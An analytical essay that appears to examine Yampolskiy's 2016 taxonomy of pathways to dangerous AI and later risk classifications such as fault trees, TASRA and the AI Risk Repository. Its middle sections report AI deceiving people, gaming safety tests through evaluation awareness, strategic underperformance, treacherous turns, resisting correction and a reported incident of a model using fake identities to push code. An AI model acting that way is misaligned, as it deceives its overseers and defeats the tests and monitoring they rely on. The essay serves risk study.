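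Yampolskiy's definition of "environment" is loose enough to include all this. It doesn't require the surroundings to be physical, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe structure as "the environment and incentives". Including competition would give the column important real cases in place of alien signals. The column could then also include job losses from automation, which Yampolskiy mentions but doesn't assign to a box, and which Zwetsloot and Dafoe list among AI's possible structural effects.

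The better case is against stretching "environment" to cover competitive pressure. No human decision causes a cosmic ray, but Uber's engineers chose to turn off the brake, and the 2016 table already has columns for human decisions. That pressure helps explain their decision but doesn't replace it. Since nearly every developer has competitors, a column that included competition could end up holding most of the table's cases. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries, and that structural risks can overlap with misuse and accidents.

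In the submarine example, the tracking system might work exactly as intended and never change, while the danger comes from how governments react to it. The table classifies systems by how they became dangerous, so it misses most of what went wrong in this case.

Rohin Shah, replying to Krueger, said that "structural" sounds to him as though no specific person or organization was in the wrong. "Environment" would give that impression even more strongly, and a company that knowingly released an unsafe system would probably welcome the label.

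Later authors recast or removed the column, but the 2016 version is most useful if it stays narrow and investigators record outside pressures separately. For the Uber crash, they could enter the engineers' decision as the cause and list the competition and the threat to the unit as outside pressures. The company could then fix the brake, and regulators could ask why its engineers had thought turning it off was safer for their jobs.

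## Danger that arises in the system itself

The last column of the 2016 table covers internal causes, meaning self-modifications that originate in the system. An example would be a car that turned off its own emergency brake, rather than having it turned off by engineers, as Uber's car did.

Under the definition, something in the system has to change, and the change has to come from the system. Several examples in boxes g and h fail at least one of these conditions.

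### Recursive self-improvement

Both boxes assume recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and uses the gains to improve itself further. It would go roughly like this:

1. Developers build a "seed" AI that is good enough at programming and research to find improvements to its own design.
2. The seed changes part of itself, such as the procedure by which it learns, and tests whether the new version works better.
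3. The better version takes over the research. It may find improvements that the seed missed, or find them sooner.
4. That version makes the next change, and the cycle repeats.

The speed depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first round takes 12 months, and every round doubles the system's research speed. If each round needs w times as much work as the one before, then:

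length of round n = 12 · (w/2)^(n−1) months

If w is 1, the rounds take 12, 6, 3 months and so on, so even infinitely many would finish within 24 months. If w is 2, every round takes 12 months and progress is steady. If w is 3, each round takes 50% longer than the last. The introduction to Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, describes a widespread belief in the AI world, which Naam doubts, that self-improvement will lead to a "fast takeoff". A fast takeoff would require w to be below 2.

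Even slow self-improvement could wear away a system's safeguards. Yampolskiy thinks continuous change will probably make the system's decisions unstable in the long term. If each round of self-improvement had a 1% chance of breaking a particular safeguard and nobody repaired it, the safeguard would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds (0.99^100). A developer who tested each version only for ability wouldn't notice the loss.

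### Which examples involve self-modification

The example that best fits the definition is an AI that removes the friendliness mechanisms its makers added. Yampolskiy thinks an advanced system would compare its internal model with the real world and discard those mechanisms as "cognitive biases". This reasoning has a gap, because a rule against hurting people isn't a belief about the world, so no such comparison can show that it is false. The system would need some other aim that the rule obstructs. If the designers gave it that aim and then added friendliness to restrain it, the case looks a lot like a design mistake.

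Only one form of wireheading fits the definition. The word comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an implanted wire. An AI would do the equivalent by raising its reward directly, without doing the work that the reward measures. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every minute in which its camera shows no dirt. It could rewrite its own score counter, which would be self-modification. It could also earn the same points by covering the camera, but then its program would be unchanged, and the mistake would be that of whoever tied the reward to the camera. Even a robot that only sits still and collects points could be dangerous, because it might resist anyone who tried to uncover the camera or correct the counter.

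In box g, the main danger is that a self-improving system becomes self-aware, emotional or independent and stops following its built-in rules. This belongs in box g if the system's own changes produced the new traits. But box c lists "drives for independence or dominance" among the unwanted behaviors that designers can cause, so the trait alone doesn't determine which box a case belongs in. Box g also includes the risk that open-ended self-improvement would need more and more resources, which might harm all life on Earth. This could happen without any change in the system's aims, and developers who start such a process without limiting its resources have arguably made a mistake.

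Learning from bad data is harder to classify. Yampolskiy mentions IBM's Watson, which picked up excessive swearing, and compares such systems to a human raised by wolves. Watson's own learning procedure produced the swearing, but it seems better to call a change internal only if the system's own choices selected it. Otherwise nearly every flaw in a modern model would count as internal, because a learning procedure produced it, and the column would include most of box c. People chose Watson's data, so its swearing counts as a mistake, like the racism that Microsoft's Tay learned from Twitter.

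Yampolskiy points out that AIs which are safe individually may be dangerous together. This can happen without any self-modification. For example, a trading program might sell whenever prices drop by 1%, which is harmless until a thousand copies run in the same market and each sale sets off the next. The cause is that people put the copies together without testing the combination. He also mentions that modules inside a single AI may have conflicting sub-goals, a problem that could also be present from the first day.

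The last example in box h is what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", in which an AI passes every test for years while it waits to take over. Its behavior changes suddenly, but its aims may have been bad from the start, and it could carry out its plan without changing its own code. If training gave it those aims, the case belongs in box c.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts treacherous turns and self-improvement under misalignment, along with systems that satisfy their instructions in ways nobody intended. The category covers harmful behavior that the AI system itself produces despite good human intentions. Google DeepMind's 2025 scheme also separates misalignment from deliberate misuse by humans, as Axios reported in *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025). "Misalignment" is a more natural heading for the treacherous turn than the 2016 taxonomy's, but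 it also covers much of box c, so it doesn't distinguish a system that changed itself from one that came out of training that way. The difference matters for repairs because developers can restore an earlier version of a system that rewrote itself, but if the fault came from training, the earlier version may have it too.

### The rebel machine

Yampolskiy thinks the film plot of a machine rebelling is probably the least likely path to dangerous AI. This seems to conflict with box g of the taxonomy, where one of the most likely routes to superintelligence may lead to a self-aware system with its own goals.

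The two statements can both be true because they are about different events. For the film plot to happen by this route, people have to create a superintelligence from a seed, it has to become self-aware and independent, and it has to decide to destroy humanity. If the chances of those steps were 60%, 10% and 10%, each given the ones before, the chance of the whole plot would be 0.6%. Most of the danger in box g doesn't need the last step, because a system that used up the resources people live on would be just as deadly without any hostility.

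Yampolskiy's claim that a rebellion is "least likely" is still too strong. His table also includes a program sent by extraterrestrials and a cosmic ray that flips the bit making an AI friendly, and he gives no reason to think a rebellion is less likely than these. He could more easily defend the weaker claim that ordinary mistakes and misuse are much more likely than a rebellion.

To carry out a treacherous turn, a system would need to know its situation well enough to tell when it was safe to act, but it wouldn't need consciousness or resentment, which the films don't distinguish from that knowledge.

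### Evidence on the treacherous turn

Nobody has observed a treacherous turn of the kind Bostrom describes, but researchers can check for the conditions it requires. The system must have aims its developers don't want, be able to recognize tests, and behave better in them than elsewhere.

There is strong evidence that models can recognize when they are being tested. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of episodes in a pre-deployment test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the US level within months.

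A model can suspect it is being tested without acting differently. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic, for which an investigator examined the model's internal states as well as its words. Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behavior. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, or it might relax because no real person could get hurt.

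Experiments on this point seem to disagree at first. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary programming task, although it almost never cheated in most of the settings built to tempt it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

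Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction when they studied how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was about had a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

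The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's sentence both announced a test and specified that it measured behavior, which is close to stating the objective. If so, models respond mainly to a test's apparent objective. That is less sinister than a plan to take over, but it still undermines the test, since a model that guesses the objective can produce the desired result.

Neither experiment could rule out a real treacherous turn, because a system waiting for an opportunity would also behave well in ordinary use. Tests are also weaker when a model can recognize them. Suppose one model in ten hides bad aims and misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognize, while honest models always pass. If the bad models never recognize a test, ten clean results reduce the chance that a model is bad from 10% to about 0.01%. If they recognize nine tests in ten, ten clean results reduce it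 only to about 6%.

There is not yet good evidence that models underperform or hide bad aims on their own initiative. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report from December 2025, states that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but that AISI had no evidence yet of spontaneous attempts. The sabotage tests by Souly and colleagues also found no confirmed case. The July 2026 incident makes these findings less reassuring, because nobody had asked those agents to deceive anyone. Newer models behaved better afterwards, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

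If tests can't settle the matter, developers can monitor systems in use and stop them before they do harm, but this is also becoming harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) concludes from pre-deployment tests that several properties that monitoring relies on are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. This makes a treacherous turn harder to catch, but it isn't evidence that any model is planning one.

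### Whether a system can act "on purpose"

Yampolskiy doesn't specify whose deliberate actions count as "on purpose", but he lists them among the external causes, and only people act deliberately in his examples for boxes a and b. The only obvious place for an AI that lies to its developers is therefore the treacherous turn in box h.

AI researchers attribute something like intention to systems. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, defines scheming as knowingly and deceptively pursuing an objective that conflicts with the developer's. One can apply most of this definition without deciding whether a machine has a mind. A false statement is deceptive in a practical sense if the system makes it because it will mislead someone, and would choose a different statement if this one no longer misled them.

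By that standard, Claude Mythos 5 deceived people deliberately in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. It invented false identities because they might mislead the maintainer into approving its code, but there is no sign that it wanted to hurt anyone.

It is difficult to judge whether the model acted knowingly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, on grounds that didn't hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. In a person, this would look like recklessness aided by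 a convenient excuse. It is less clear in a model, because its answer to a direct question may not reflect what guides it during a task. Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly recommend that testers treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

The 2016 table classifies how a system became dangerous. Mythos 5 was already dangerous when it deceived, so its deception doesn't require a new column. If its readiness to deceive was an unintended result of training, as seems likely, the cause is a mistake even if each lie was deliberate.

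The taxonomy's lack of a place for deliberate acts by an AI matters when such an act makes a system dangerous or keeps it dangerous. Suppose a model in training hides its aims so that its developers will leave them alone. It has acted to prevent a change, so "self-modification" is the wrong name for what it did. Or suppose one AI hacks another and reverses its goal. The cause is deliberate and external to the victim, so the case fits box b well if the hacker needn't be human. The AI Risk Repository later avoided the problem by recording who or what caused a risk separately from whether the cause was intentional.

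### AI that helps build its successor

One AI can also affect another by helping to create it, and AI companies now use their models for this. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* interview of November 29 in which Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said recursive self-improvement played a major part in the quality and fast release of the company's Gemini 4 models. The company released four of them between October 13 and November 18. AI systems help its researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. But Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the process runs on its own, and said people would keep overseeing it.

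Google's earlier *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) sounded more cautious. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and concluded that AI was automating some components while humans remained involved. Some of the difference may be emphasis, and three of the four releases came after Argon. Large gains in parts of a process can also produce only a small gain overall. If finding bugs takes 20% of the time needed to build a model and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project still takes 82% as long as before.

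Suppose an older model generates training data that makes its successor deceptive. Whether the cause is internal depends on what counts as "the system". The cause is external to the successor if each model is a separate system, since another system produced the data, but internal if the whole line of models is one changing system. Yampolskiy's picture of growing a superintelligence from a seed favors the second view, because the seed and the superintelligence it becomes are the same AI.

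That picture doesn't fit Gemini 4 well. People decide which model to train, which data to use and whether to release the result, and the older model continues to exist beside the new one. For current practice, it is more accurate to call the cause external and name the older model as its source. If the older model introduced the flaw by accident, the case belongs in box c. If it planted the flaw to serve its own aim, the closest fit is box a, with an AI as the saboteur. "Internal" would be more accurate if a system chose and made its own changes, and became the changed system, without a human decision in between.

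An investigator who blames only the successor may retrain it with data from the same older model and reintroduce the flaw. The older model may also have worked on other systems, and the company would have to check all of them. If someone had secretly trained the older model to serve him, and it passed that loyalty on, the investigator would have to trace the problem past the older model to that person.

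## Whether the eight boxes overlap or leave gaps

Yampolskiy admits that most of the problems in his 2016 table fit several boxes, so he lists each one only where he thinks it is most likely to occur. For example, a careless engineer, a saboteur and an older AI may all have contributed to a flaw that one model passes to the next, but the table lists it in only one box.

Applying that rule requires knowing where a problem is most likely to occur. Yampolskiy lists the reversed sign in box b, as the work of a hacker, but OpenAI's reversed sign in 2019 was a mistake made before release, which belongs in box c. He offers no evidence that such mistakes are rarer than attacks, though one case doesn't prove that they are more common.

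People usually want the classes in a classification to cover every case without overlapping. Sorting people by age in whole years achieves this, but sorting them by hobby doesn't, because some people have several hobbies and others have none.

Overlap does little harm if the table is only a checklist, but it causes problems when someone assigns numbers to the boxes. In *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, Carlson (2019) went through the dangers in several taxonomies, including Yampolskiy's, and looked for safety measures against each. Carlson considers the overlap helpful because it makes this search more thorough.

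### Adding up the boxes

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe that involves sabotage during development (box a) at 5%, and the chance of one that involves a design mistake (box c) at 4%. If these were separate routes to catastrophe, the total would be 9%. But suppose there is a 3% chance of a catastrophe that involves both, because a saboteur takes advantage of a design mistake. Then:

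P(a or c) = P(a) + P(c) − P(a and c) = 5% + 4% − 3% = 6%

Simple addition overstates the risk by half, and with eight boxes the error could be much larger. If each box had a 2% chance, the total risk could range from 2% (if every catastrophe involved all eight boxes) to 16% (if none involved more than one).

Even with the correct total, the forecaster can't tell how much preventing one of the causes would reduce the risk. The 6% consists of 2% for sabotage alone, 1% for a mistake alone and 3% for both. If the catastrophes in that 3% need both causes, stopping all sabotage would cut the total risk to 1%, a reduction of five-sixths. If the mistake would be enough to cause them without sabotage, the risk would fall only to 4%, a reduction of a third.

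### One theft in three boxes

Suppose a company keeps an unreleased chemistry model on a server with a weak password. A thief copies the model and sells it to a gang. The gang uses it for months to run an ordinary drug laboratory, then retrains it to design poisons.

The weak password is a mistake before deployment, which suggests box c. The theft belongs in box a, where Yampolskiy lists theft of software still in development. The retraining fits box b, because the gang deliberately changed a model it was already relying on.

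Suppose there is a 20% chance that the server is badly protected, a 10% chance that someone then steals the model, and a 50% chance that the thief's customers then retrain it and cause a disaster. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%. A forecaster who entered 1% in each of the three boxes and added them up would get 3%.

The mistake would also distort decisions about prevention. Every step in this story is necessary, so halving the chance of any one step halves the whole risk. If the boxes instead held three unrelated routes, each with a 1% chance, halving the chance of one would reduce the total risk by only about a sixth.

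A stricter reading of the table counts the case once instead of three times. The rows show when a system acquired its dangerous property. Only the retraining changed the model, not the password or the theft, so the case belongs in box b. But recording only the retraining leaves out the weak password, which the company could have fixed in a minute. Such cases are probably common, since Landwehr and colleagues concluded from their work on software flaws that security breaches, like accidents, typically have several causes.

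### Keeping the questions apart

Landwehr and colleagues separately recorded how and when each flaw entered the system and where in the system it appeared. Yampolskiy's table doesn't include location. An engineer can't do much about a flaw in an AI system until she knows where it is, for example in the training data, the weights, a safety filter or a faulty chip.

The 1994 taxonomy also records overlap and doubt. One of its cases is a rigged compiler (compilers turn source code into a form a computer can run) that could install copies of itself and a secret way past the Unix operating system's password check. Landwehr and colleagues classified it primarily as a self-copying program and secondarily as a "trapdoor". If they weren't sure when or where a flaw had entered, they chose the most probable category and added a question mark.

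They also accepted that one incident can contain several flaws. For example, if a programmer plants a malicious program that leaks secrets through a channel the designers never meant to create, the program and the channel count as separate flaws, the first probably malicious and the second probably inadvertent. An investigator could similarly record the stolen chemistry model as one incident with three entries.

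Separate answers can also reveal patterns. Of the 50 flaws in the 1994 collection, nine entered while the software was in operation. All nine were malicious, compared with only one of the other 41. Landwehr and colleagues warn that they didn't choose a representative sample, so the figures are weak evidence about software in general. But a larger collection sorted in this way could help a company decide whether to spend money on code review or virus protection.

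Even so, they made their categories exclusive and complete only "where feasible", and found that this was often impossible, especially in the finer subdivisions. For example, they file unintended channels under "intentional but non-malicious" because such channels often arise in features that the designers wanted.

Ten years later, Landwehr helped to write a more elaborate scheme. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, classified faults by eight questions with two answers each. The 2016 table deals with only some of them:

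| Question | Possible answers | Treatment in the 2016 table |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | Development or use | The two rows |
| Boundary | Inside or outside the system | "Independently" against the other columns |
| Natural or human cause | Natural or human-made | Partly, under "environment" |
| Dimension | Hardware or software | None |
| Objective | Malicious or not | Partly, under "on purpose" |
| Intent | Deliberate or not | "On purpose" against "by mistake" |
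| Capability | Accident or incompetence | None |
| Persistence | Permanent or temporary | None |

Eight two-way questions give 256 (2⁸) combinations of answers. Many make no sense. For example, a cosmic ray has no objective, intent or professional training. Avizienis and colleagues identified 31 likely combinations and thought people might find more.

The table shows why Yampolskiy's columns overlap. "On purpose" and "by mistake" concern intent, "environment" mostly concerns human involvement, and "independently" concerns where the change came from. Because these are different questions, one danger can fit several columns, and classifying it more carefully won't remove the overlap. For example, a saboteur might build a self-improving AI so that it later removes its own safeguards, a danger that is both on purpose and independent.

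The two schemes also use "external" differently. Yampolskiy calls a design mistake external because people caused it. Avizienis and colleagues call a software bug internal because it is inside the system, and they reserve "external" for things that come from outside it, such as attacks and radiation.

Their usage has the advantage of showing that many dangers need two faults, since an external fault can usually do harm only if the system already has an internal weakness. When an intruder's program exploits a bug, they classify the attack as a malicious fault from the use phase and the bug, typically, as an innocent slip from development. They see a similar pair when a physical disturbance gets through poor shielding. In the 2016 table, many attacks on deployed systems would therefore need box b for the attack and box c for the weakness.

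The scheme also separates malice from intent. When engineers accept a weakness to save money or make a system faster, the fault is deliberate but not malicious. This describes the decision to turn off the emergency brake in Uber's test car better than either of Yampolskiy's columns does. But Avizienis and colleagues add that people who make such decisions don't realize at the time that the result is a fault. So a developer who knowingly releases a dangerous system is still hard to place using the scheme's eight questions.

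Maintenance is easier to classify because Avizienis and colleagues count changes to a system in use as development. If a company's June retraining makes its chatbot encourage delusions, that is a development fault. This precision requires answering up to eight questions for each fault, which may be too much work for a quick sorting of incidents.

### How causes combine

Adding more questions gives a better description of each fault, but it doesn't show which faults have to occur together. Engineers in fields such as nuclear safety show this with fault trees, which start with the disaster and work backward to its causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it are necessary, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. The fault tree for the stolen chemistry model would have an AND gate above the weak password, the theft and the retraining.

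Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for a superintelligence that seizes control from humanity. They and Yampolskiy commented on drafts of each other's papers. In their tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions:

- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
- People build a seed AI that can do so.
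- Containment fails.
- People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

If each condition had a 50% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were met, the chance of catastrophe would be about 1.6%. Yampolskiy's boxes mostly concern the fourth condition. A cosmic ray that flipped the friendliness bit of a well-contained system would make the system dangerous in his sense, but the system wouldn't cause this catastrophe unless containment also failed.

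Under the fourth condition, Barrett and Baum list five kinds of failure, each possible before or during the AI's takeoff. People may make no attempt at safety, rely on a wrong theory, implement a good theory badly, suffer interference from an adversary, or fail in some other way. This scheme looks much like the 2016 table, but the categories only partly match. Theory failures fit Yampolskiy's category of mistakes, and most interference fits his category of dangers created on purpose, though the adversary may be another AI. Implementation failure includes both coding errors and hardware glitches, which Yampolskiy separates. "No attempt" has no clear counterpart among his columns.

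In some places, Barrett and Baum don't know which gate to use, so they draw one labeled "AND/OR?". Designers might build four kinds of safety measure into a seed AI, including safe goals, goals that stay stable as the AI improves itself, and openness to correction. Any one kind might be enough, or the AI might need all four. Suppose each measure has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others. If one working measure is enough, the chance that safety fails is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If all four have to work, it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Uncertainty about how the measures combine matters far more here than a small error in the 20%.

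The tree covers much less than Yampolskiy's table and has no place for a voice-cloning fraud or a misheard command. Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because they thought them too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The tree is still useful for planning because it shows which failures have to coincide.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes how analysts use fault trees to find "minimal cut sets", which are combinations of failures that together cause a disaster but wouldn't if any one of them were prevented. By contrast, it says, accounts of catastrophic AI risk that describe actors, capabilities and pathways are hard to use directly for ranking safety measures or setting risk limits. The 2016 table is also hard to use directly for these purposes.

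### Dangers without a box

Barrett and Baum put "other" nodes in their tree for possibilities they hadn't thought of. Yampolskiy's "environment" column can also include unforeseen dangers, but only those from a system's surroundings.

Critch and Russell used a different method in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of AI risks to whole societies. They built a decision tree, in which the answer to each question leads to the next. If the answers at every step cover all the possibilities, the end points do too. The questions are whose actions led to the risk, whether those people were unified and whether they acted deliberately. One of the six end points is for harms where no single institution is primarily responsible, and it also serves as a hedge in case the other five leave something out.

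Critch and Russell say that Yampolskiy's taxonomy doesn't cover everything because it assumes that an AI's creators share one intention. When several companies build systems with different aims, there may be no shared intention to classify. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage.

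Yampolskiy's example of individually safe AIs that are dangerous together is close to this case, but he puts it under self-modification, which the crash didn't require. Box f could apply if the other companies' programs count as part of each program's environment. But then every company could blame the others' software, and the classification wouldn't help a regulator. The criticism is therefore largely right, although the deeper problem is that the table classifies one system at a time.

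Failures to act are another gap. Avizienis and colleagues explicitly count omissions as human-made faults. If a company learns that criminals can abuse its model and decides to do nothing, its inaction doesn't fit well under either "on purpose" or "by mistake" in the 2016 table.

Turning the four columns into a chain of questions would easily close some of these gaps. Did the system change itself? If not, did something a person did or failed to do cause the change? If so, did anyone intend the danger? Every change would have exactly one place, but the order of the questions would hide some causes. If a programmer's bug led a seed AI to rewrite itself badly, the first question would put the case under "independently", and nobody would ask about the bug. The flash crash would still have no place, because it didn't require any system to change.

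Complete coverage alone also doesn't make a taxonomy very useful. As Critch and Russell point out, one could sort risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number, and the two classes would cover every risk without being helpful.

Carlson considers completeness more important and writes that Yampolskiy ends his taxonomy by calling a formal proof of it important. Yampolskiy's preprint contains no such statement, so the claim needs to be checked against the version that AAAI Press published before anyone repeats it. A proof might also achieve less than Carlson hopes. Carlson proposes eleven safety measures, many based on blockchain records, and tests them against the dangers that Yampolskiy and others describe. Adding a class called "everything else" would make the taxonomy trivial to prove complete, but the proof wouldn't show whether the eleven measures work against anything in that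 class.

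## What later catalogues kept, dropped and counted

Other authors have used the 2016 table despite its overlaps and gaps. They have sorted real incidents with it, borrowed its columns for a survey of catastrophic risks and based a large database's causal classification on it. Nearly all of them changed the table, and they changed "environment" and "independently" the most.

### Sorting cases with the original boxes

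*Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (Otjacques, 2017) kept all eight boxes of the table and applied them to machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data. Otjacques wrote the paper for a business ethics certificate at the Louvain School of Management in Belgium. It covers what companies should disclose about decisions they leave to algorithms.

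Otjacques divides box a into cases where the official designers set out to build something dangerous, such as an autonomous killing drone, and cases where someone sabotages a system that its designers meant to be safe. The division is useful because a company can protect itself from saboteurs by checking its code and staff, but those checks don't stop an organization that wants a dangerous system.

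Otjacques had experimental evidence for box b that Yampolskiy lacked. Researchers had fooled an image classifier by putting stickers on road signs. It mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign in every test, and a right-turn sign for either a stop sign or an added-lane sign. Placing this case in box b follows Yampolskiy's own practice, since he puts lying to an AI there. If the case were classified by when the weakness arose, it would belong in box c, because the stickers didn't change the classifier, which had probably been just as easy to fool since its training.

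Otjacques had more trouble with box e, calling its cases futuristic and knowing of no real one. The paper also changes what those cases are without saying so. Yampolskiy imagined people receiving a complete AI from extraterrestrials, whereas Otjacques imagines them feeding an extraterrestrial signal to a learning system. People choose the training data in Otjacques's version, which makes the case look more like an ordinary mistake.

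Three years later, Aliman and colleagues dropped the last two columns. They were designing a tool for "AI observatories", bodies that monitor AI's effects and inform regulators, and wanted only kinds of risk that had already occurred. They also excluded any future AI that could consciously create and understand explanations, an ability they think only humans have so far. These limits are a good reason to drop "independently", since most of Yampolskiy's examples there involve a superhuman machine, but a weaker reason to drop "environment", because hardware faults were already common.

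The four remaining categories still didn't cover everything. Aliman and colleagues describe a pattern they call "automated disconcertion", in which people doubt real recordings because they know that convincing fakes exist. In Gabon, for example, many people wrongly believed that an official video of the president was a deepfake, and this contributed to a failed coup. They also describe "automated peer pressure", in which users of AI-driven social media feel pushed to conform although nobody is consciously pushing them.

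They attach the first pattern to box a and the second to box c, but list both as extras. That is sensible, because neither pattern requires any further change in an AI system. The harm spreads through people's reactions, as it would with the submarine-tracking system. Keeping the "environment" column wouldn't have helped, because that column covers things that affect an AI system, and here the AI affects society.

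Aliman and colleagues also couldn't classify some cases with confidence. When several influences combined, they sometimes couldn't tell whether a mistake was made before or after deployment. They suggest that observatories publish their sources so that outsiders can correct the classification, which is probably more useful than writing a rule for every case.

### Asking what could have gone worse

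Aliman and colleagues then used the boxes for something that Yampolskiy hadn't tried. They went through their real incidents and asked whether each could plausibly have turned out much worse. The method has four steps:

1. Assign each incident to a box.
2. Group similar incidents within the box.
3. Try to imagine a plausible version of each incident in which somebody dies, and discard the incident if none comes to mind in a reasonable time.
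4. Keep every group that still contains an incident.

The results below count the two extra patterns as groups.

| Box | Groups at the start | Groups with a plausible lethal version |
|---|---|---|
| a (on purpose, pre-deployment) | 7 | 5 |
| b (on purpose, post-deployment) | 1 | 1 |
| c (by mistake, pre-deployment) | 6 | 1 |
| d (by mistake, post-deployment) | 1 | 1 |

Six of the eight groups of deliberate acts remained, compared with two of the seven groups of mistakes. This seems to support Yampolskiy's view that deliberately dangerous AI is the worst kind. The remaining groups include fake pornography, which could drive a victim to suicide, and disinformation, which could incite someone to violence. Impersonation fraud was dropped, although it had caused some of the largest financial losses on the list.

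But this is weak evidence. Aliman and colleagues offer the exercise as an illustration, and the result depends on what they happened to think of. They discarded from box c a group of biased systems, including some that made inaccurate medical diagnoses, though a patient could die because a program missed a tumor. The method is better for finding dangers that deserve attention than for comparing the boxes.

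### How competition became a cause

The survey by Hendrycks and colleagues has four main headings, each with its own type of cause: malicious use (intentional), the AI race (environmental or structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). They cite Yampolskiy's paper in the sentence that names these causes. The four causes correspond to the four columns of his taxonomy, but the survey drops its two rows, which divide the pathways by timing.

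Only the first column kept roughly its old meaning. Under "By mistake", Yampolskiy was mostly concerned with flaws in the system itself, such as bugs and badly chosen goals. Hendrycks and colleagues focus instead on how organizations work. They compare AI developers to the organizations behind the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters, and worry about weak safety cultures and managers who suppress warnings.

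The "environment" category changed even more. Instead of alien signals and cosmic rays, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss armies and companies that rush out unsafe AI because they fear losing to a rival. They add that competition among AIs could work like natural selection and favor selfish ones. They treat competition as the same kind of cause as a terrorist attack or a bug. In their conclusion, they call all four categories "proximate causes", the causes closest to the harm, although competition usually acts earlier in the chain of events.

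In one example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a race leads a company to save money on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and someone uses the leaked system to do harm. The race, the poor security and the malicious user come under three different headings, although they all contribute to the same disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss such connections. They chose their headings to guide policy, and a separate heading for competition makes sense for that purpose because the remedies include regulation and international agreements.

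The last column, internal causes, also grew. Yampolskiy limited it to self-modification, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues include any loss of control over an AI's goals. One of their examples is "proxy gaming", in which an AI pursues a flawed objective to an extreme. Yampolskiy would call that a mistake if people chose the flawed objective. Counts of "internal" dangers under the two schemes therefore can't be compared.

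Grey and Segerie handle competition better. They list three causes (misuse, misalignment and systemic effects) and, separately, "risk amplifiers", which make every kind of risk more likely or more severe. The amplifiers include race dynamics and corporate indifference, so someone using the scheme can record both what went wrong and what pressure made it more likely. However, the scheme also lists accidents as an amplifier, which leaves some accidents with no obvious cause. If a simple bug makes a program misread medical scans, for example, nobody has misused it, it isn't pursuing a goal of its own, and the fault has nothing to do with wider social systems.

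### How the AI Risk Repository rebuilt the table

Slattery and colleagues made the most thorough revision. They wanted a common classification for risks drawn from many published frameworks, because they had noticed that writers on AI risk often use one word for different problems, or different words for the same problem. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

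Slattery and colleagues used a method called best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers choose an existing classification, try to sort their material with it, revise it where the material doesn't fit, and repeat until the categories are stable. They did this twice, because some frameworks describe how risks arise and others describe the resulting harms. They started from a taxonomy of language-model risks for the harms and from the 2016 table for the causes.

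They say they chose it because it was often cited, simple, comprehensive and clear enough in its definitions. At the time, it had 116 citations, the fifth most among the papers they had identified. By November 2025 it had 138 but had fallen to seventeenth as newer papers overtook it. Their praise for its definitions is a little surprising, since they had to work out for themselves what "deployment" meant.

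Their first step was to split Yampolskiy's columns into two variables, which they called cause and intent. They kept timing as a third. The eight boxes then looked like this:

| 2016 boxes | Cause | Intent |
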